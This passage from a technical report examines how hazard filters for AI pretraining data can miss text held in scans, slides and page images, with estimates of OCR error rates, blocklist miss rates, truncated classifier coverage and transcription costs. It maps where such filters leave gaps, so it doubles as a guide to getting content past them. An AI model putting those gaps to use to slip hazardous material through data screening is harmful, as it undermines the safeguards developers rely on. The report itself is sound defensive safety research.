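Their technical content is also old. Of the volumes with a usable date, 89% appeared between 1820 and 1920. Science is one of the 20 subject areas that Cargnelutti and colleagues identified, but most of this science predates modern molecular biology. Books from the later twentieth century are more of a concern, since they are more useful to an engineer or a biologist and publishers often still hold the copyright. Harvard's count of transcripts may not apply to home scans of such books posted online.

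Langlais and colleagues also rely on transcribed scans. Their cultural collection includes about two million books from one online library, and newspapers and periodicals from national collections. As with Harvard's books, the great majority of this material is of historical interest and has already been transcribed.

### Slides, screenshots and pictures on web pages

Slides are common in technical teaching and mix typed text with pasted pictures. Foppiano found that PDFs made with PowerPoint account for 2.24% of files but only 0.82% of extracted tokens. That is about 1,500 tokens per file, a little over a third of the average. Slides contain few words by design, and some of their words are in pictures that Tika can't process, but the token count alone can't be used to separate these two causes.

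It does put a rough limit on the amount. If the pictures in these files held as many words as the typed text, they would add less than 1% to the text of the corpus. The figure leaves out slides made with other programs, and PowerPoint files that nobody converted to PDF. Common Crawl generally doesn't keep office files such as Word and Excel documents, as Turski and colleagues point out, so presentations in their original format are probably missing as well. A developer who collected lecture slides directly from universities could have a far larger share of slides than the web average.

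Screenshots and words inside web images are much harder to count, because the PDF studies cover only those that appear in PDFs. Common Crawl keeps files that its crawler classifies as text, and Turski and colleagues list images among the files it leaves out. A corpus built from Common Crawl therefore contains a web page's text but not the words in its photographs, charts and screenshots. Those words can only enter training if the developer downloads the images separately, as developers of multimodal models (models that process images as well as text) do.

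Much of this material is probably not technical, such as advertisements, memes and screenshots of conversations. The technical part includes photographed data plates, screenshots of settings panels and tables pasted into forums as pictures. Often the same information also exists as text on the manufacturer's website. Turski and colleagues note that there is no easy way to detect whether an image contains text, which helps explain why a careful count is difficult.

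### An estimate for PDFs

By a rough estimate, 100 to 230 million of the 1.29 billion files in Hugging Face's pool are pixel-only PDFs. The range comes from Foppiano's 8.1% and Turski and colleagues' 18.1%, the lowest and highest rates in the table that approximate the share of PDFs that are entirely images. The 13% from Hugging Face's labels lies between them.

Hugging Face's finished corpus, with duplicates removed, has 2.9 trillion tokens in 475 million documents. If pixel-only documents are as long as other PDFs, their 8.1% to 18.1% share of files would hold about 240 to 530 billion tokens. If 32% of that text is academic research, as in the German part of the corpus, between 75 and 170 billion tokens of research would be pixel-only.

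The estimate's weakest assumptions are about the length and subject of scanned PDFs. Scans may well include more forms, letters and official notices than other PDFs do. If they are half as long as other files and half as likely to be academic, the low end falls to under 20 billion tokens. If they are twice as long, because many are books and reports, the high end roughly doubles. The estimate also assumes that documents in other languages resemble German ones. It includes history and literature as well as engineering and biology, so the amount of technical text must be smaller. Text on any one hazardous subject would be a small fraction of that.

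This estimate leaves out documents with only some of their text in images. If a third of the 475 million documents have such text, as in Turski and colleagues' sample, and each of those has 100 words of it on average, they would add about 16 billion words, many of them in logos. The estimate also leaves out PDFs that crawlers can't reach. Wyatt mentions those on private networks and behind logins, where companies and laboratories keep much of their technical paperwork. Images on web pages are missing too, and could be the largest omission for a model that trains on images.

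## Transcribed scans and what a filter makes of them

On route (b), OCR turns scanned pages into transcripts before training, and a hazard filter can check the transcripts. How well this works depends on how many words the OCR gets right and whether the developer filters the transcripts at all.

### From page image to transcript

olmOCR, the tool that Poznanski and colleagues released in February 2025, works in much the same way as most newer systems. The software draws the page as an image 1,024 pixels along its longer side and passes it to the model's vision encoder. If the page has a text layer, the software also copies out some of its characters with their positions and adds them to the prompt. The model, which has seven billion parameters, then writes out the page in reading order, one token at a time. It starts with a few facts about the page, such as its language and whether it is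 sideways. If the page needs turning, the software rotates the image and runs the model again.

The model learned to do this by imitating GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model from OpenAI. The team had GPT-4o transcribe nearly 260,000 pages and fine-tuned the smaller model on the results. On average, 87.5% of the smaller model's words matched GPT-4o's, but on 158 of 1,221 pages (13%), fewer than 70% did. Two runs of GPT-4o on the same pages matched on an average of 95.4% of words. These figures measure agreement, so a mistake that both models make counts as a match.

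Scans are harder to transcribe than digital pages because they have no text layer to add to the prompt. When Poznanski and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the image, it tended to complete unfinished sentences and invent text where the image was unclear. Adding the extracted characters made this much rarer. They report that olmOCR still does well on pages without a text layer, but the pump manual would have no extracted characters to help prevent these errors.

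Hugging Face used a different vision-language model, RolmOCR, for the files that its classifier sent to OCR. It chose RolmOCR after tests in May 2025, mainly for its good results and reasonable speed.

### Accuracy since 2025

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops olmOCR, tests OCR systems with small pass-or-fail checks, such as whether a certain phrase appears exactly as printed, whether two passages come in the right order, or whether a table cell has the right neighbour. The overall score on this benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, is the average pass rate over eight categories. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) reports a score of 68.2 for the first olmOCR and 82.4 for its successor. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.5 for the developers' own model and 90.2 and 90.1 for two competitors. Although the developers are comparing their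 own product with others, the margin is so small that the choice between these systems hardly matters for screening.

The overall score is a poor measure of performance on old documents, which make up only one of the eight categories. On old scans, olmOCR 2 passed 47.7% of the checks, and the best of the eight competing systems passed 50.4%. A single wrong letter is enough to fail a check for an exact phrase, so many of these transcripts may still be quite readable. But the same error would make a blocklist miss the phrase, because a blocklist also searches for exact strings. Older technical documents are the most likely to exist only as scans, so this category is probably more relevant to the leakage problem than the other seven.

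Other benchmarks use normalised edit distance, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct a transcript, divided by the length of the text. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) gives distances between 0.040 and 0.064 for five recent models on OmniDocBench, a set of 1,651 varied PDF pages. Distances are much larger on the harder Wild-OmniDocBench, ranging from 0.146 to 0.403 in *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). GLM-OCR's distance rises from 0.044 on the ordinary set to 0.151 on the harder one. In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), olmOCR 2 does worse on real-world pages than on clean ones, with an overall score of 45 compared with 58.

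Edit distance counts more than misread letters, so a model can score 0.05 while misreading fewer than 5% of them. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo point out that it heavily penalises a caption that the model puts after a paragraph instead of before it, though either position is correct. An error rate of 2% to 5% for decent pages, and perhaps 15% for bad ones, is therefore a cautious assumption.

### What goes wrong

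The most common failure Poznanski and colleagues met while developing olmOCR was looping, in which the model repeats the same token, line or paragraph until it reaches its length limit. Their software then tries again with more randomness in the choice of words. If that keeps failing, it uses the page's text layer instead, so a pixel-only page yields no text. RolmOCR also looped, and Hugging Face added a check that stops loops early, which raised RolmOCR's speed from 4.1 to 5.17 pages a second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

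About 50.6 million files, roughly 14% of those Hugging Face sent through OCR, never produced a transcript. Hugging Face doesn't break these losses down by cause, and not all of the files were scans, so the rate for scans alone could be higher or lower. A model can't learn anything from a file lost at this point unless the developer also trains on page images.

Some transcripts contain text that isn't on the page. Hugging Face found that RolmOCR produced fluent paragraphs for blank pages and for pages with only pictures. For a page with only decorative handwriting, it wrote about networks and the complexity of modern society. These paragraphs always started with "The" followed by a line break, so Hugging Face searched for that pattern and had a second model check the suspicious pages. It estimates that the problem affects about 0.1% of pages, which would be roughly four million pages if the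 transcribed files average 13 pages, as Turski and colleagues' PDFs do. The estimate covers only invented text that follows the pattern, and Hugging Face warns that such models can also make up names, tables or whole pages in ways that are hard to detect. The first olmOCR also invented text on blank pages, because a bug had removed every blank page from its training examples. Fixing this didn't change its benchmark score, so a good score doesn't rule out invented text.

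Missing text is a more serious problem for a hazard filter than invented text, which is mostly a nuisance. Rangapur and colleagues note that small transcription models often cut long tables short, lose rows or misplace cells when a table has merged cells, and that most describe or skip charts instead of writing out the data. *AdaParse* (Siebenschuh, Hippe and colleagues, 2025) compared seven programs for extracting text from scientific PDFs and found substituted words, scrambled letters, extra spaces, and damage to the character strings that chemists use to write down molecules. The worst failure was a missing page, and it occurred in the program that was otherwise the most accurate.

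Parsing also damages text. The broken tables in Hugging Face's corpus came from a simple parser that guessed at the columns. Hugging Face also had a model grade the quality of extracted text from 0 to 3, and keeping only text that scored at least 2.5 would have removed 64.2% of the data. That figure covers parsed and transcribed files together, and many of the faults were minor. But Hugging Face's example of a minor fault is a sentence with spaces between its letters, which people can read easily but where a string search would miss every word. Hugging Face decided against using this filter because models trained on the cleaner text did hardly any better.

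### Which filters developers apply to transcripts

Once it had the text, Hugging Face ran a series of filters over parsed and transcribed files alike. For English, the numbers went as follows:

| Step | What it removed or separated | English documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Documents in other languages | 582.7 million |
| Exact duplicates | Identical texts | 363.7 million |
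| Spam model | Fake book previews stuffed with keywords | 313.4 million |
| Near duplicates | Texts with mostly the same wording | 206.9 million |
| Educational score (smaller edition only) | All but the highest-scoring texts | 23.0 million |

Hugging Face also deleted email and internet addresses, repeated headers and footers, and the invented paragraphs. None of these steps was a hazard filter. The educational score might remove some hazardous text by accident, because the grading instructions call for high scores for material suited to pupils up to grade school and lower scores for concepts too complex for them. A specialist paper on bacterial toxins should score poorly. The main corpus has no such step, and other developers train on it.

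In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026), a group at the University of Ljubljana, adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Slovene. They used text from Hugging Face's corpus and their own transcripts of old newspapers, journals and books from the national library. The library text came to 12.8 billion tokens, about an eighth of the data in the main stage of training. Some scans already had transcripts, but these were so poor that the team ran OCR again. They then deleted embedded images, repaired Slovene letters such as č and š, and cut paragraphs that were implausibly long or appeared more than a hundred times. A language model also filtered out empty pages and boilerplate. All these steps dealt with text quality, which is understandable for old newspapers, but the same procedure would let through a hazardous document with a tidy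 transcript.

The Allen Institute for AI built another large PDF corpus for its Olmo 3 language models. According to Hugging Face, it didn't come from Common Crawl. To select web pages for training olmOCR, the institute began with 240 million crawled PDFs and dropped documents that weren't in English, fillable forms, files that a parser couldn't open, and files with spam keywords or very little text. These were also quality filters, but they were meant to choose examples for an OCR model, and the institute may have screened the Olmo 3 corpus differently. It estimates that about 60% of the selected pages were academic, so a hazard filter would have more to remove from a collection like this than from an average web crawl.

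### How many errors a blocklist can absorb

The filtering studies described earlier didn't test their filters on OCR output, but error rates give some idea of the loss. If OCR has an independent 2% chance of getting each character wrong, a 12-letter word has about a 78% chance (0.98^12) of coming out intact, and a two-word term with 24 letters has about a 62% chance.

O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist marks a document when it finds at least two listed terms. The next table gives the chance that it marks a document in which 12-letter terms occur two, three, five or ten times, assuming every occurrence counts.

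| Character error rate | One term intact | 2 occurrences | 3 occurrences | 5 occurrences | 10 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 62% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% | 56% | 86% | 99% |
| 15% | 14% | 2% | 5% | 15% | 43% |

A blocklist is more likely to catch long scans than short ones. It should catch a scanned textbook that uses its technical terms on every page at any of these error rates, since even at 15% a document with 30 occurrences has a 94% chance of being marked. A one-page scan with two or three terms has a good chance of getting through even at a 5% error rate. Most pixel-only text in a corpus is in long documents, so a blocklist would catch most of it. Short data sheets, single tables and drawings are more likely to get through.

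Errors in real scans cluster in a smudge, a faded column or a dark corner, which helps a blocklist on average. If a tenth of a page has a character error rate of 20% and the rest is perfect, the average is 2%, and 91% of 12-letter words survive, compared with 78% if the errors were spread evenly. But in a short document, all the terms may be in the damaged part. Unlike older OCR, vision-language models are more likely to write a wrong but correctly spelled word, or leave out a passage, than to garble individual letters. Estimates based on single characters don't cover these mistakes.

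A developer can reduce the loss by searching for near matches. If the search allows one wrong letter, a 12-letter term is found 98% of the time at a 2% error rate and 88% of the time at 5%. Allowing more errors causes false alarms. Siebenschuh and colleagues mention that only two edits separate "hyperthyroidism" from "hypothyroidism", which doctors treat in opposite ways. A filter for medical text would need to catch both, so confusing them does no harm, but many pairs of similar words are unrelated.

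It is harder to recognise a scan as a copy of a typed document that the filter has already removed. Programs that look for near copies often compare runs of several words. If each run has five words of five letters, and the scanning software misreads 2% of letters, about 60% of the runs survive intact. The typed and scanned versions then share about 43% of their distinct runs. Hugging Face's search for near duplicates compares 32 groups of ten numerical fingerprints and reports a match if all ten agree in any group. If it used runs of that length, it would match the two versions less than 1% of the time. To use this method on scans, a developer would need to loosen the settings considerably or correct the spelling first.

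Transcription errors also affect the model that trains on the text. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) compared models trained on OCR output with models trained on corrected versions of the same texts in four languages, and found that results worsened steeply as the OCR got worse. A transcript so bad that a blocklist misses everything in it probably teaches a model little. When the errors are moderate, a model can still learn from the words around a misspelled key term, while a string search would miss the term. The paper's models were small by current standards, and a large one may cope better.

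### Classifiers on noisy text

A classifier doesn't depend on any one word, so it should tolerate errors better than a blocklist. The older research is divided on how much errors affect classifiers. *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019) cites an earlier conclusion that noise of up to 40% did not harm text classification. But Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, found that pretrained language models were not robust to text from real OCR engines. *Evaluating BERT-based Scientific Relation Classifiers for Scholarly Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) also reports that noise clearly affected models that identify how two scientific terms in a sentence are related.

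The amount of text may explain part of the difference. A classifier that names the topic of a whole article can lose many words and still be right, but one that judges a single sentence has few other words to rely on. If so, classifiers and blocklists are both less reliable on short scans. Both later papers found that training the classifier on noisy text helped. Xu and colleagues made theirs by adding simulated OCR errors to clean examples, and a developer of a hazard filter could do the same with little extra work.

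Celadon, which looks for toxic language in historical documents, is the closest thing to a content filter designed for transcripts. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that an existing toxicity classifier wrongly flagged old public-domain texts. It gave scores of up to 0.99 to harmless passages with archaic wording, and high scores to texts in Spanish, Portuguese or French that contained OCR errors. In a hazard filter, such false alarms would lead the developer to discard harmless books but wouldn't let hazardous text through.

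Langlais and colleagues, who used Celadon on their own corpus, report that it was trained on 600,000 samples of public-domain text in nine languages, OCR errors included. Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, labelled the samples after the developers adjusted its instructions so that its labels would match a small set of human ones. Celadon performs about as well as that model and processes 100,000 samples in five minutes instead of 3.4 hours, though it may not work on web text without changes. It detects toxic language rather than hazardous knowledge, but the method would carry over, with a large model labelling real transcripts and a small one learning from them. O'Brien and colleagues don't mention OCR output among their classifier's training examples, so its behaviour on transcripts is unknown.

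### Long documents

Classifiers usually process a limited amount of text at a time. Hugging Face ran its spam and educational-value classifiers on the first 2,048 tokens of each document. For documents over 10,000 characters, it also ran them on the last 2,048 tokens and kept the higher score. The median document in the corpus has about 5,300 characters, so most were scored in full, but one in twenty has more than about 68,000. At four characters per token, the classifiers covered less than a quarter of those documents. They would have covered 15% of a 27,300-token manual like the one in the earlier example.

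Scoring only the start of a document is adequate for spam, since a fake book preview usually looks fake from the first page. But hazardous detail may well be in a middle chapter, and the start of a book is often a title page, a preface and a table of contents. A hazard filter can avoid this problem by splitting each document into chunks and scoring them all, as O'Brien and colleagues did. This takes more compute, but their word list had already cleared most documents before the classifier ran. With transcripts, however, a long scan with garbled terms might pass the word list and never reach the classifier. It would be safer to send every transcript to the classifier, whatever the word list finds.

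### Transcribing everything first

The simplest remedy for pixel-only text is to transcribe every page and then filter the transcripts. Hugging Face couldn't afford this for its own PDFs, and the table estimates the cost. Turski and colleagues' corpus has 14.5 million pages in 1.1 million files, or about 13.2 pages per file. The estimate uses Poznanski and colleagues' price of $190 per million pages, which allows for a second attempt at 20% of pages. The computing time assumes RolmOCR's speed of 5.17 pages a second.

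| PDFs to transcribe | Files | Pages | Cost with olmOCR | Hours on one H100 with RolmOCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-only files, low estimate | 100 million | 1.3 billion | $250,000 | 71,000 |
| Pixel-only files, high estimate | 230 million | 3.0 billion | $580,000 | 163,000 |
| Files that Hugging Face sent to OCR | 369 million | 4.9 billion | $920,000 | 261,000 |
| Every PDF in the pool | 1.29 billion | 17.0 billion | $3.2 million | 914,000 |

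Transcribing the whole pool would take a thousand H100s about 38 days. At the rental price that Poznanski and colleagues assumed, $2.69 an hour, it would cost $2.5 million. The page count is the weakest part of the estimate, because the figure of 13.2 pages per file comes from a corpus that favoured variety. Costs are falling. Rangapur and colleagues report about ten pages a second on a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, which would cut the total to 472,000 chip-hours. GPT-4o, at the cheapest rate available in early 2025, would have cost $6,240 per million pages, or more than $100 million for the pool, so transcription on this scale only became practical with small specialised models.

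Developers also have a reason besides safety to pay for good transcripts. Poznanski and colleagues continued training a language model on 50 billion tokens of academic papers, once with text from an older extraction tool and once with olmOCR's version of the same papers. The olmOCR version raised the model's average score on six tests from 53.9 to 55.2. This modest gain offsets part of the cost of transcribing for safety.

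A developer could save most of the money by transcribing only the files that need it. Siebenschuh and colleagues' system first extracts the text with a fast parser and uses the result to predict whether a slower program would do better. It sends at most 5% of files to the slow program, runs 17 times faster than using that program for everything, and is slightly more accurate on average. But this kind of selection is designed to produce good text overall, so the system would probably not send on the slide with the pasted screenshot, and the screenshot's words would stay untranscribed. To catch them, the developer would need to run OCR on every page that contains an image, even if the text layer looks fine.

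If the developer intends to train on the page images, the transcripts are needed only for checking. Invented paragraphs then cause at most an occasional false alarm, because they never enter the training data. Misreadings become more serious, because the filter checks the faulty transcript while the model trains on the original page. If the model trained on the transcript, it would get the same OCR errors as the filter.

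## Page images in multimodal training data and what developers screen

On route (c), a text filter can check only the text that accompanies a picture, so what it catches depends on how many of the picture's words that text repeats. Developers of multimodal models use four main kinds of data, which differ a good deal in their accompanying text.

| Kind of data | Text that comes with the image | Words a text filter would miss |
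|---|---|---|
| Image with a caption | A short description, usually from a web page | Any words in the picture that the caption doesn't repeat |
| Page image with its transcript | All the words on the page, apart from OCR errors | Passages that the OCR left out or misread |
| Page image with questions and answers | The facts that the questions cover | The rest of the page |
| Interleaved document | The paragraphs around each picture | Words inside figures, tables and equations |

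### Captions and the words in the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat the text in their images. They used a program to transcribe the text in images from LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion images and captions from the web, and compared the transcriptions with the captions. Of 1.99 billion images, 54.6% contained text. The images with the most text included posters, book covers, advertisements, television screenshots and PowerPoint slides.

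Overall, 15.4% of the words in the captions also appeared in the picture, or 30.5% if near matches count, which allows for misread letters. Among images that contained text, the shares were 28.2% and 55.8%. About 61% of the captions for those images had at least one exact word in common with the picture. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 90%, which its own counts don't support.)

How much a hazard filter can catch depends on the opposite measure, the share of the picture's words that appear in the caption, which the team didn't report. If a slide has a five-word title and 90 words of instructions, and the caption repeats only the title, all the caption's words appear in the picture, but the filter can check only five of the slide's 95 words. A classifier might still flag the slide if the title names the subject plainly, but O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist would need two listed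 terms in those five words to flag it.

LAION's selection method explains some of the overlap. Its developers kept only pairs that scored at least 0.28 on CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture and a caption match. When Lin and colleagues painted over the text in the pictures, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297, compared with 0.326 when they painted over randomly chosen areas of the same kind. So selection with CLIP favours pictures whose words the caption repeats, which makes a text filter slightly more useful on this data than on unselected images.

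The transcription program worked poorly on images with more than 100 words, which made up about 2% of the collection. That is still some 40 million images with at least four billion words, and any scanned pages and crowded slides would be among them. Most of this text is unlikely to be technical. Many web images are also too small for dense text to be legible, so a model can't learn it.

### Page images with their transcripts

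To learn to transcribe, a model needs images of text paired with the correct text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of multimodal models from Alibaba, describes a set of 30 million such examples. Specialised OCR models drafted the text and an earlier Qwen model corrected it, without any human labelling. For whole documents, the team collected three million PDFs from Common Crawl, split equally among ten document types, and added four million internal documents. Training examples for long documents contain several page images followed by the text of all those pages.

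The developer already has transcripts of these pages, so a hazard filter can work well on them. But the filter has to run on the transcripts as well as on the ordinary text corpus, and a developer who prepares the two separately could overlook this.

If a page's transcript fails the check, the developer has to delete the page image too. Filtering single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did, is less suitable for page images because a word removed from the transcript would still be legible in the image.

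### Questions and answers about documents

Developers also train models on documents by asking them questions about a page. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) describes Docmatix, a dataset of 9.5 million questions and answers about 2.4 million page images from 1.3 million PDFs. To create it, the developers gave existing transcripts of the PDFs to Phi-3-small, a Microsoft language model, with five different prompts for writing questions. They then discarded the 15% of pairs that contained code or an answer marking the question as unanswerable.

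The answers total 392 million tokens, or about 160 per page image. Foppiano reports an average of 4,100 tokens per PDF, and Turski and colleagues report an average of 13 pages, which together imply roughly 300 tokens on a typical page. The answers could therefore cover at most about half of the text, and less if they repeat each other. Other sets in the same paper cover much less. DocVQA has 33 answer tokens per image across about 10,000 document images, and OCR-VQA has 37 across 166,000 images.

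If the pump manual were in such a dataset, four questions about a page might ask for the manufacturer, the model number, the date and the title of the table. The bolt torques in the table would then appear in the image but not in the text. The best time to screen this kind of data is while building it, because the full transcript is at hand. A developer who downloads the finished dataset would have to transcribe the pages again or find the original transcripts.

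Developers usually add question-and-answer data late in training. The same team built Idefics3, an open model based on Llama 3.1, and Docmatix supplied about 10% of the answer tokens used to fine-tune it after pretraining. A hazard filter that ran only on the pretraining corpus would therefore not have checked Docmatix. Developers have a reason to use this data, because a small model's score on a test of document questions rose from 60.1 to 71.4 after it trained on a fraction of Docmatix.

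### Interleaved PDFs

*MINT-1T* (2024) describes an open dataset of one trillion text tokens and 3.4 billion images, arranged in reading order. PDFs from Common Crawl supply 93 billion of the tokens, and most of these PDFs are about science. The team extracted the text layer and dropped every page without text, which excludes plain scans like the pump manual. They also dropped files over 50 megabytes, which probably consist mostly of large images, and files over 50 pages. In Foppiano's corpus, files over 50 pages held more than half of the text.

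The pictures on the remaining pages stay in the dataset. The team discarded images from web pages if one side was more than twice as long as the other. For PDFs, they raised the limit to three times because the stricter rule threw out scientific figures and tables. A table that an author pasted in as a picture therefore enters training as pixels.

Dropping pages without text also misses some scans. A scanned page with a machine-printed stamp or page number has a little extractable text, so it passes and enters the dataset as an image. The team's later rules on text quality would probably remove a document made up entirely of such pages, but they might not remove a typed report with a scanned appendix.

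*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a newer method. The team focused on documents about life sciences, chemistry and materials, and processed them in four steps.

1. A parser called MinerU2.5-Pro runs OCR on each page and identifies its headings, paragraphs, images, tables and equations.
2. The software cuts three kinds of item out of the page as separate pictures: ordinary images, tables, and equations that stand on their own line.
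3. It puts the text and the cut-out pictures back together in reading order.
4. It keeps only the pages whose pictures help a model predict the text, joins them in their original order, and splits long documents into chunks of up to 256,000 tokens.

The selection in the last step depends on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a text has N tokens and the model assigns probability p to each actual next token, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The team calculates the perplexity of a page's text twice, once from the text alone and once with the pictures in place, and calls the difference the visual gain. For example, if a reaction diagram lowers the perplexity of its page from 12 to 9, the visual gain is 3. Advertisements and decorative images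 have a gain close to zero. People review the results, and each field has its own threshold.

Because the parser uses OCR, it turns a scanned paper's paragraphs into characters that a hazard filter could check. Tables in a typed PDF are usually in the text layer, but this method turns them into pictures, and the team doesn't mention whether a transcript stays in the text. If it doesn't, the processing itself creates pixel-only text, and quantities, temperatures and yields could be missing from the extracted text even when the PDF had a perfect text layer. Estimates based on the number of scanned files don't include this pixel-only text.

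In most cases the surrounding paragraphs would still reveal the subject. A paper about a dangerous substance normally names it many times in its prose, and a filter that removes the whole document also removes its tables. The risk is greater if the filter removes only single passages or tokens and leaves the images in place. It is also greater for documents such as data sheets, which have little prose and put nearly all the detail in tables.

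Visual gain measures relevance, not hazard, so a page with a clear diagram of a dangerous procedure would score as well as any other page with a useful diagram. The team describe several quality checks in their account of pretraining but don't mention a hazard filter. The model also trains on whole rendered pages without accompanying text, which is route (d).

### What developers report removing

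Most of the image screening that developers describe targets sexual content, labeled NSFW ("not safe for work"). The *MINT-1T* team ran an NSFW detector on every image and discarded any document with a flagged image. They also replaced email and IP addresses in the text and removed documents whose URLs contained certain words.

*MONET* (2026), on an open dataset for training image generators, describes stricter screening of the same type. The team kept images from LAION only if they also appeared in a later edition that its publishers had checked for safety, which removed 1.29 million. They then deleted every image that any of three detectors flagged, which removed another 1.19 million. As a final check, they searched the dataset for the 100 images most similar to a few known NSFW images and found nothing more to remove. The screening cut the collection by 2.1%, to 118.6 million images.

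An NSFW detector classifies images by their appearance, and a page of dangerous instructions looks much like a page about pump seals. A developer can therefore screen images in several ways without checking any of the words in them.

*Xuanwu* (2026), on a multimodal model for content platforms, describes broader screening. In some of its data, a safety model intercepts "NSFW and other violating content", removing about 17.2% of what the team calls high-risk dynamic data. The team doesn't define "other violating content" in that passage. It presumably means content that breaks a platform's rules, which may or may not cover technical instructions.

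The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is OpenAI's safety document for a model that processes text, images and sound in one network. It states that OpenAI filtered out "data that could contribute to harmful content or information hazards", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. It separately describes filtering image generation datasets for "explicit content such as graphic sexual material and CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). The first item refers only to "data", so it is unclear whether the filter for weapons-related material covered images. The card also doesn't mention whether anyone transcribed the words in images before applying that filter. OpenAI's practice may have changed since 2024.

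OpenAI doesn't rely on filtering pretraining data, on the grounds that it can't deal with harms that depend on context. That objection is fair for insults or violent scenes, where the same picture may be news or abuse, but weaker for precise technical knowledge, where O'Brien and colleagues' filters worked well.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that developers can transcribe page images without screening the text for hazardous knowledge. The American company Reflection ran OCR on a very large collection of PDFs for Beam, a text model, and checked the output closely for repetition, blank pages and low confidence. The safety filters the report describes for this stage remove personal data and NSFW content, and it lists "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" as future work. Because the scanned words entered the corpus as text, a hazard filter could have checked them,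 and adding one would take little more than running it over the existing text.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained only on images that had passed a safety filter all still produced some unsafe images. The rate was 23.1% for one training set of 1.49 million real photographs. This result doesn't transfer directly to hazardous knowledge, because a generator can perhaps combine harmless elements into an unsafe scene, but a model can't easily work out an exact temperature or quantity from harmless pages.

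### Transcribing images only to check them

The most direct way to screen text in images is to transcribe all of it, run the hazard filter on the transcripts, and delete the images that fail. By the earlier estimates, this costs little for PDFs, and it need not cost much for web images either.

Lin and colleagues ran a text-spotting program on almost two billion images. A developer could save money by doing the same to find the images that contain words, then sending only those to a better OCR model. At olmOCR's price of $190 per million pages, transcribing the roughly 1.08 billion LAION images with text would cost about $206,000. Transcribing only the 40 million or so with more than 100 words would cost under $8,000. These images matter most because a few words on a poster can't hold much technical detail.

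Besides being prone to OCR errors, this method handles drawings poorly, because a transcript of a circuit diagram or a molecular structure would contain only its labels.

### Classifiers that process the image

A developer could instead train a small classifier that takes the image's visual tokens and returns a score for the whole image. Beam's developers already do a simpler version of this to detect blank pages from the picture instead of the transcript. Their detector finds 96.5% of blank pages and wrongly discards 0.06% of clean pages.

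*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes UniFilter, the best example of a classifier that assesses images and text together to select good training data. UniFilter joins a vision encoder to a language model with half a billion parameters, and can process either one image with a caption or a whole document with several images. To make 80,000 examples, the team had Claude 3 Sonnet write text for real web images at four levels of quality, from unrelated captions to detailed and accurate ones. UniFilter had an F1 score of 0.938 on the examples held back for testing.

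UniFilter scores documents for quality, and its standard works against hazard screening. Its team defines the best documents as detailed ones with images that add information to the text. An illustrated technical manual on a dangerous subject would fit this definition well.

With different labels, UniFilter's design could score hazard. Speed shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since UniFilter processes 130 samples a second and RolmOCR transcribes about five pages a second, although the hardware may differ. But UniFilter is fast partly because it reduces each image to 144 visual tokens, which is probably too few to make out the words on a full page. If a page needs about 1,000 visual tokens, as in olmOCR, and processing time grows in proportion, UniFilter would process around 19 pages a second, still nearly four times as fast as RolmOCR.

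Training data could be harder to find. Existing image safety models are mostly for moderation, which means deciding what users may upload or what an image generator may show them. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes an open model from Google, lists three categories: sexually explicit images, violence and gore, and dangerous content. *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes another moderation model, notes that public image datasets are fewer and smaller than text datasets and cover a narrower range of harms. Its team assembled about 4.5 million multimodal examples, compared with 45.2 million text examples from open sources. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes the same shortage, with many harmful scenes too rare on the web, so its team used seven image generators to produce 26.8 million candidate pictures.

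Pictures of text are much easier to make than pictures of rare scenes. A developer who has labelled documents for a text filter can turn them into page images, add blur, stains and crooked edges, and train an image classifier on them with the same labels. O'Brien and colleagues' labelled documents would be enough to start with. The developer would also have to test the classifier on genuine scans, because artificial examples may have misled Chen and colleagues.

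### Searching for similar images

Some developers already have a tool that could help find hazardous images in training data. *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a database that stores hundreds of millions of images as vectors of 1,024 numbers, with similar images having similar vectors. Researchers can search it with a picture or a typed description, and the developers use the results to find good scientific images and raise their share in the training data. A safety team could run the same kind of search with descriptions of hazardous subjects and remove the matches. *MONET* used a similar method to search for images resembling known NSFW ones.

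A vector of that size probably captures a page's subject better than its exact wording. It should be good enough to pick out pages for OCR or human review, but a search that returns nothing would be weak evidence that a collection is clean.

### Excluding images by source

A developer can also screen images by source. The simplest rule is to remove all images and page images from any document the text filter removes, including copies in the question-and-answer sets. This requires a record of each image's source file, which developers can easily lose when they combine datasets from several publishers.

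Copies of a known picture are easier to trace. OpenAI fingerprinted images whose owners had asked it not to use them, and removed every copy from GPT-4o's training data. The same procedure would remove known hazardous pictures. It wouldn't catch a new scan of a book whose earlier scan had been fingerprinted, because the new scan differs from the old one in nearly every pixel.

The most cautious rule is to keep any picture with more than a few words out of training unless a filter has checked its transcript. The *MINT-1T* team did nearly this for scanned pages by dropping every page without text, although their purpose was to get usable documents. Such a rule also excludes harmless scans like the pump manual, unless the developer transcribes them.

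## Models that learn language from pictures of text

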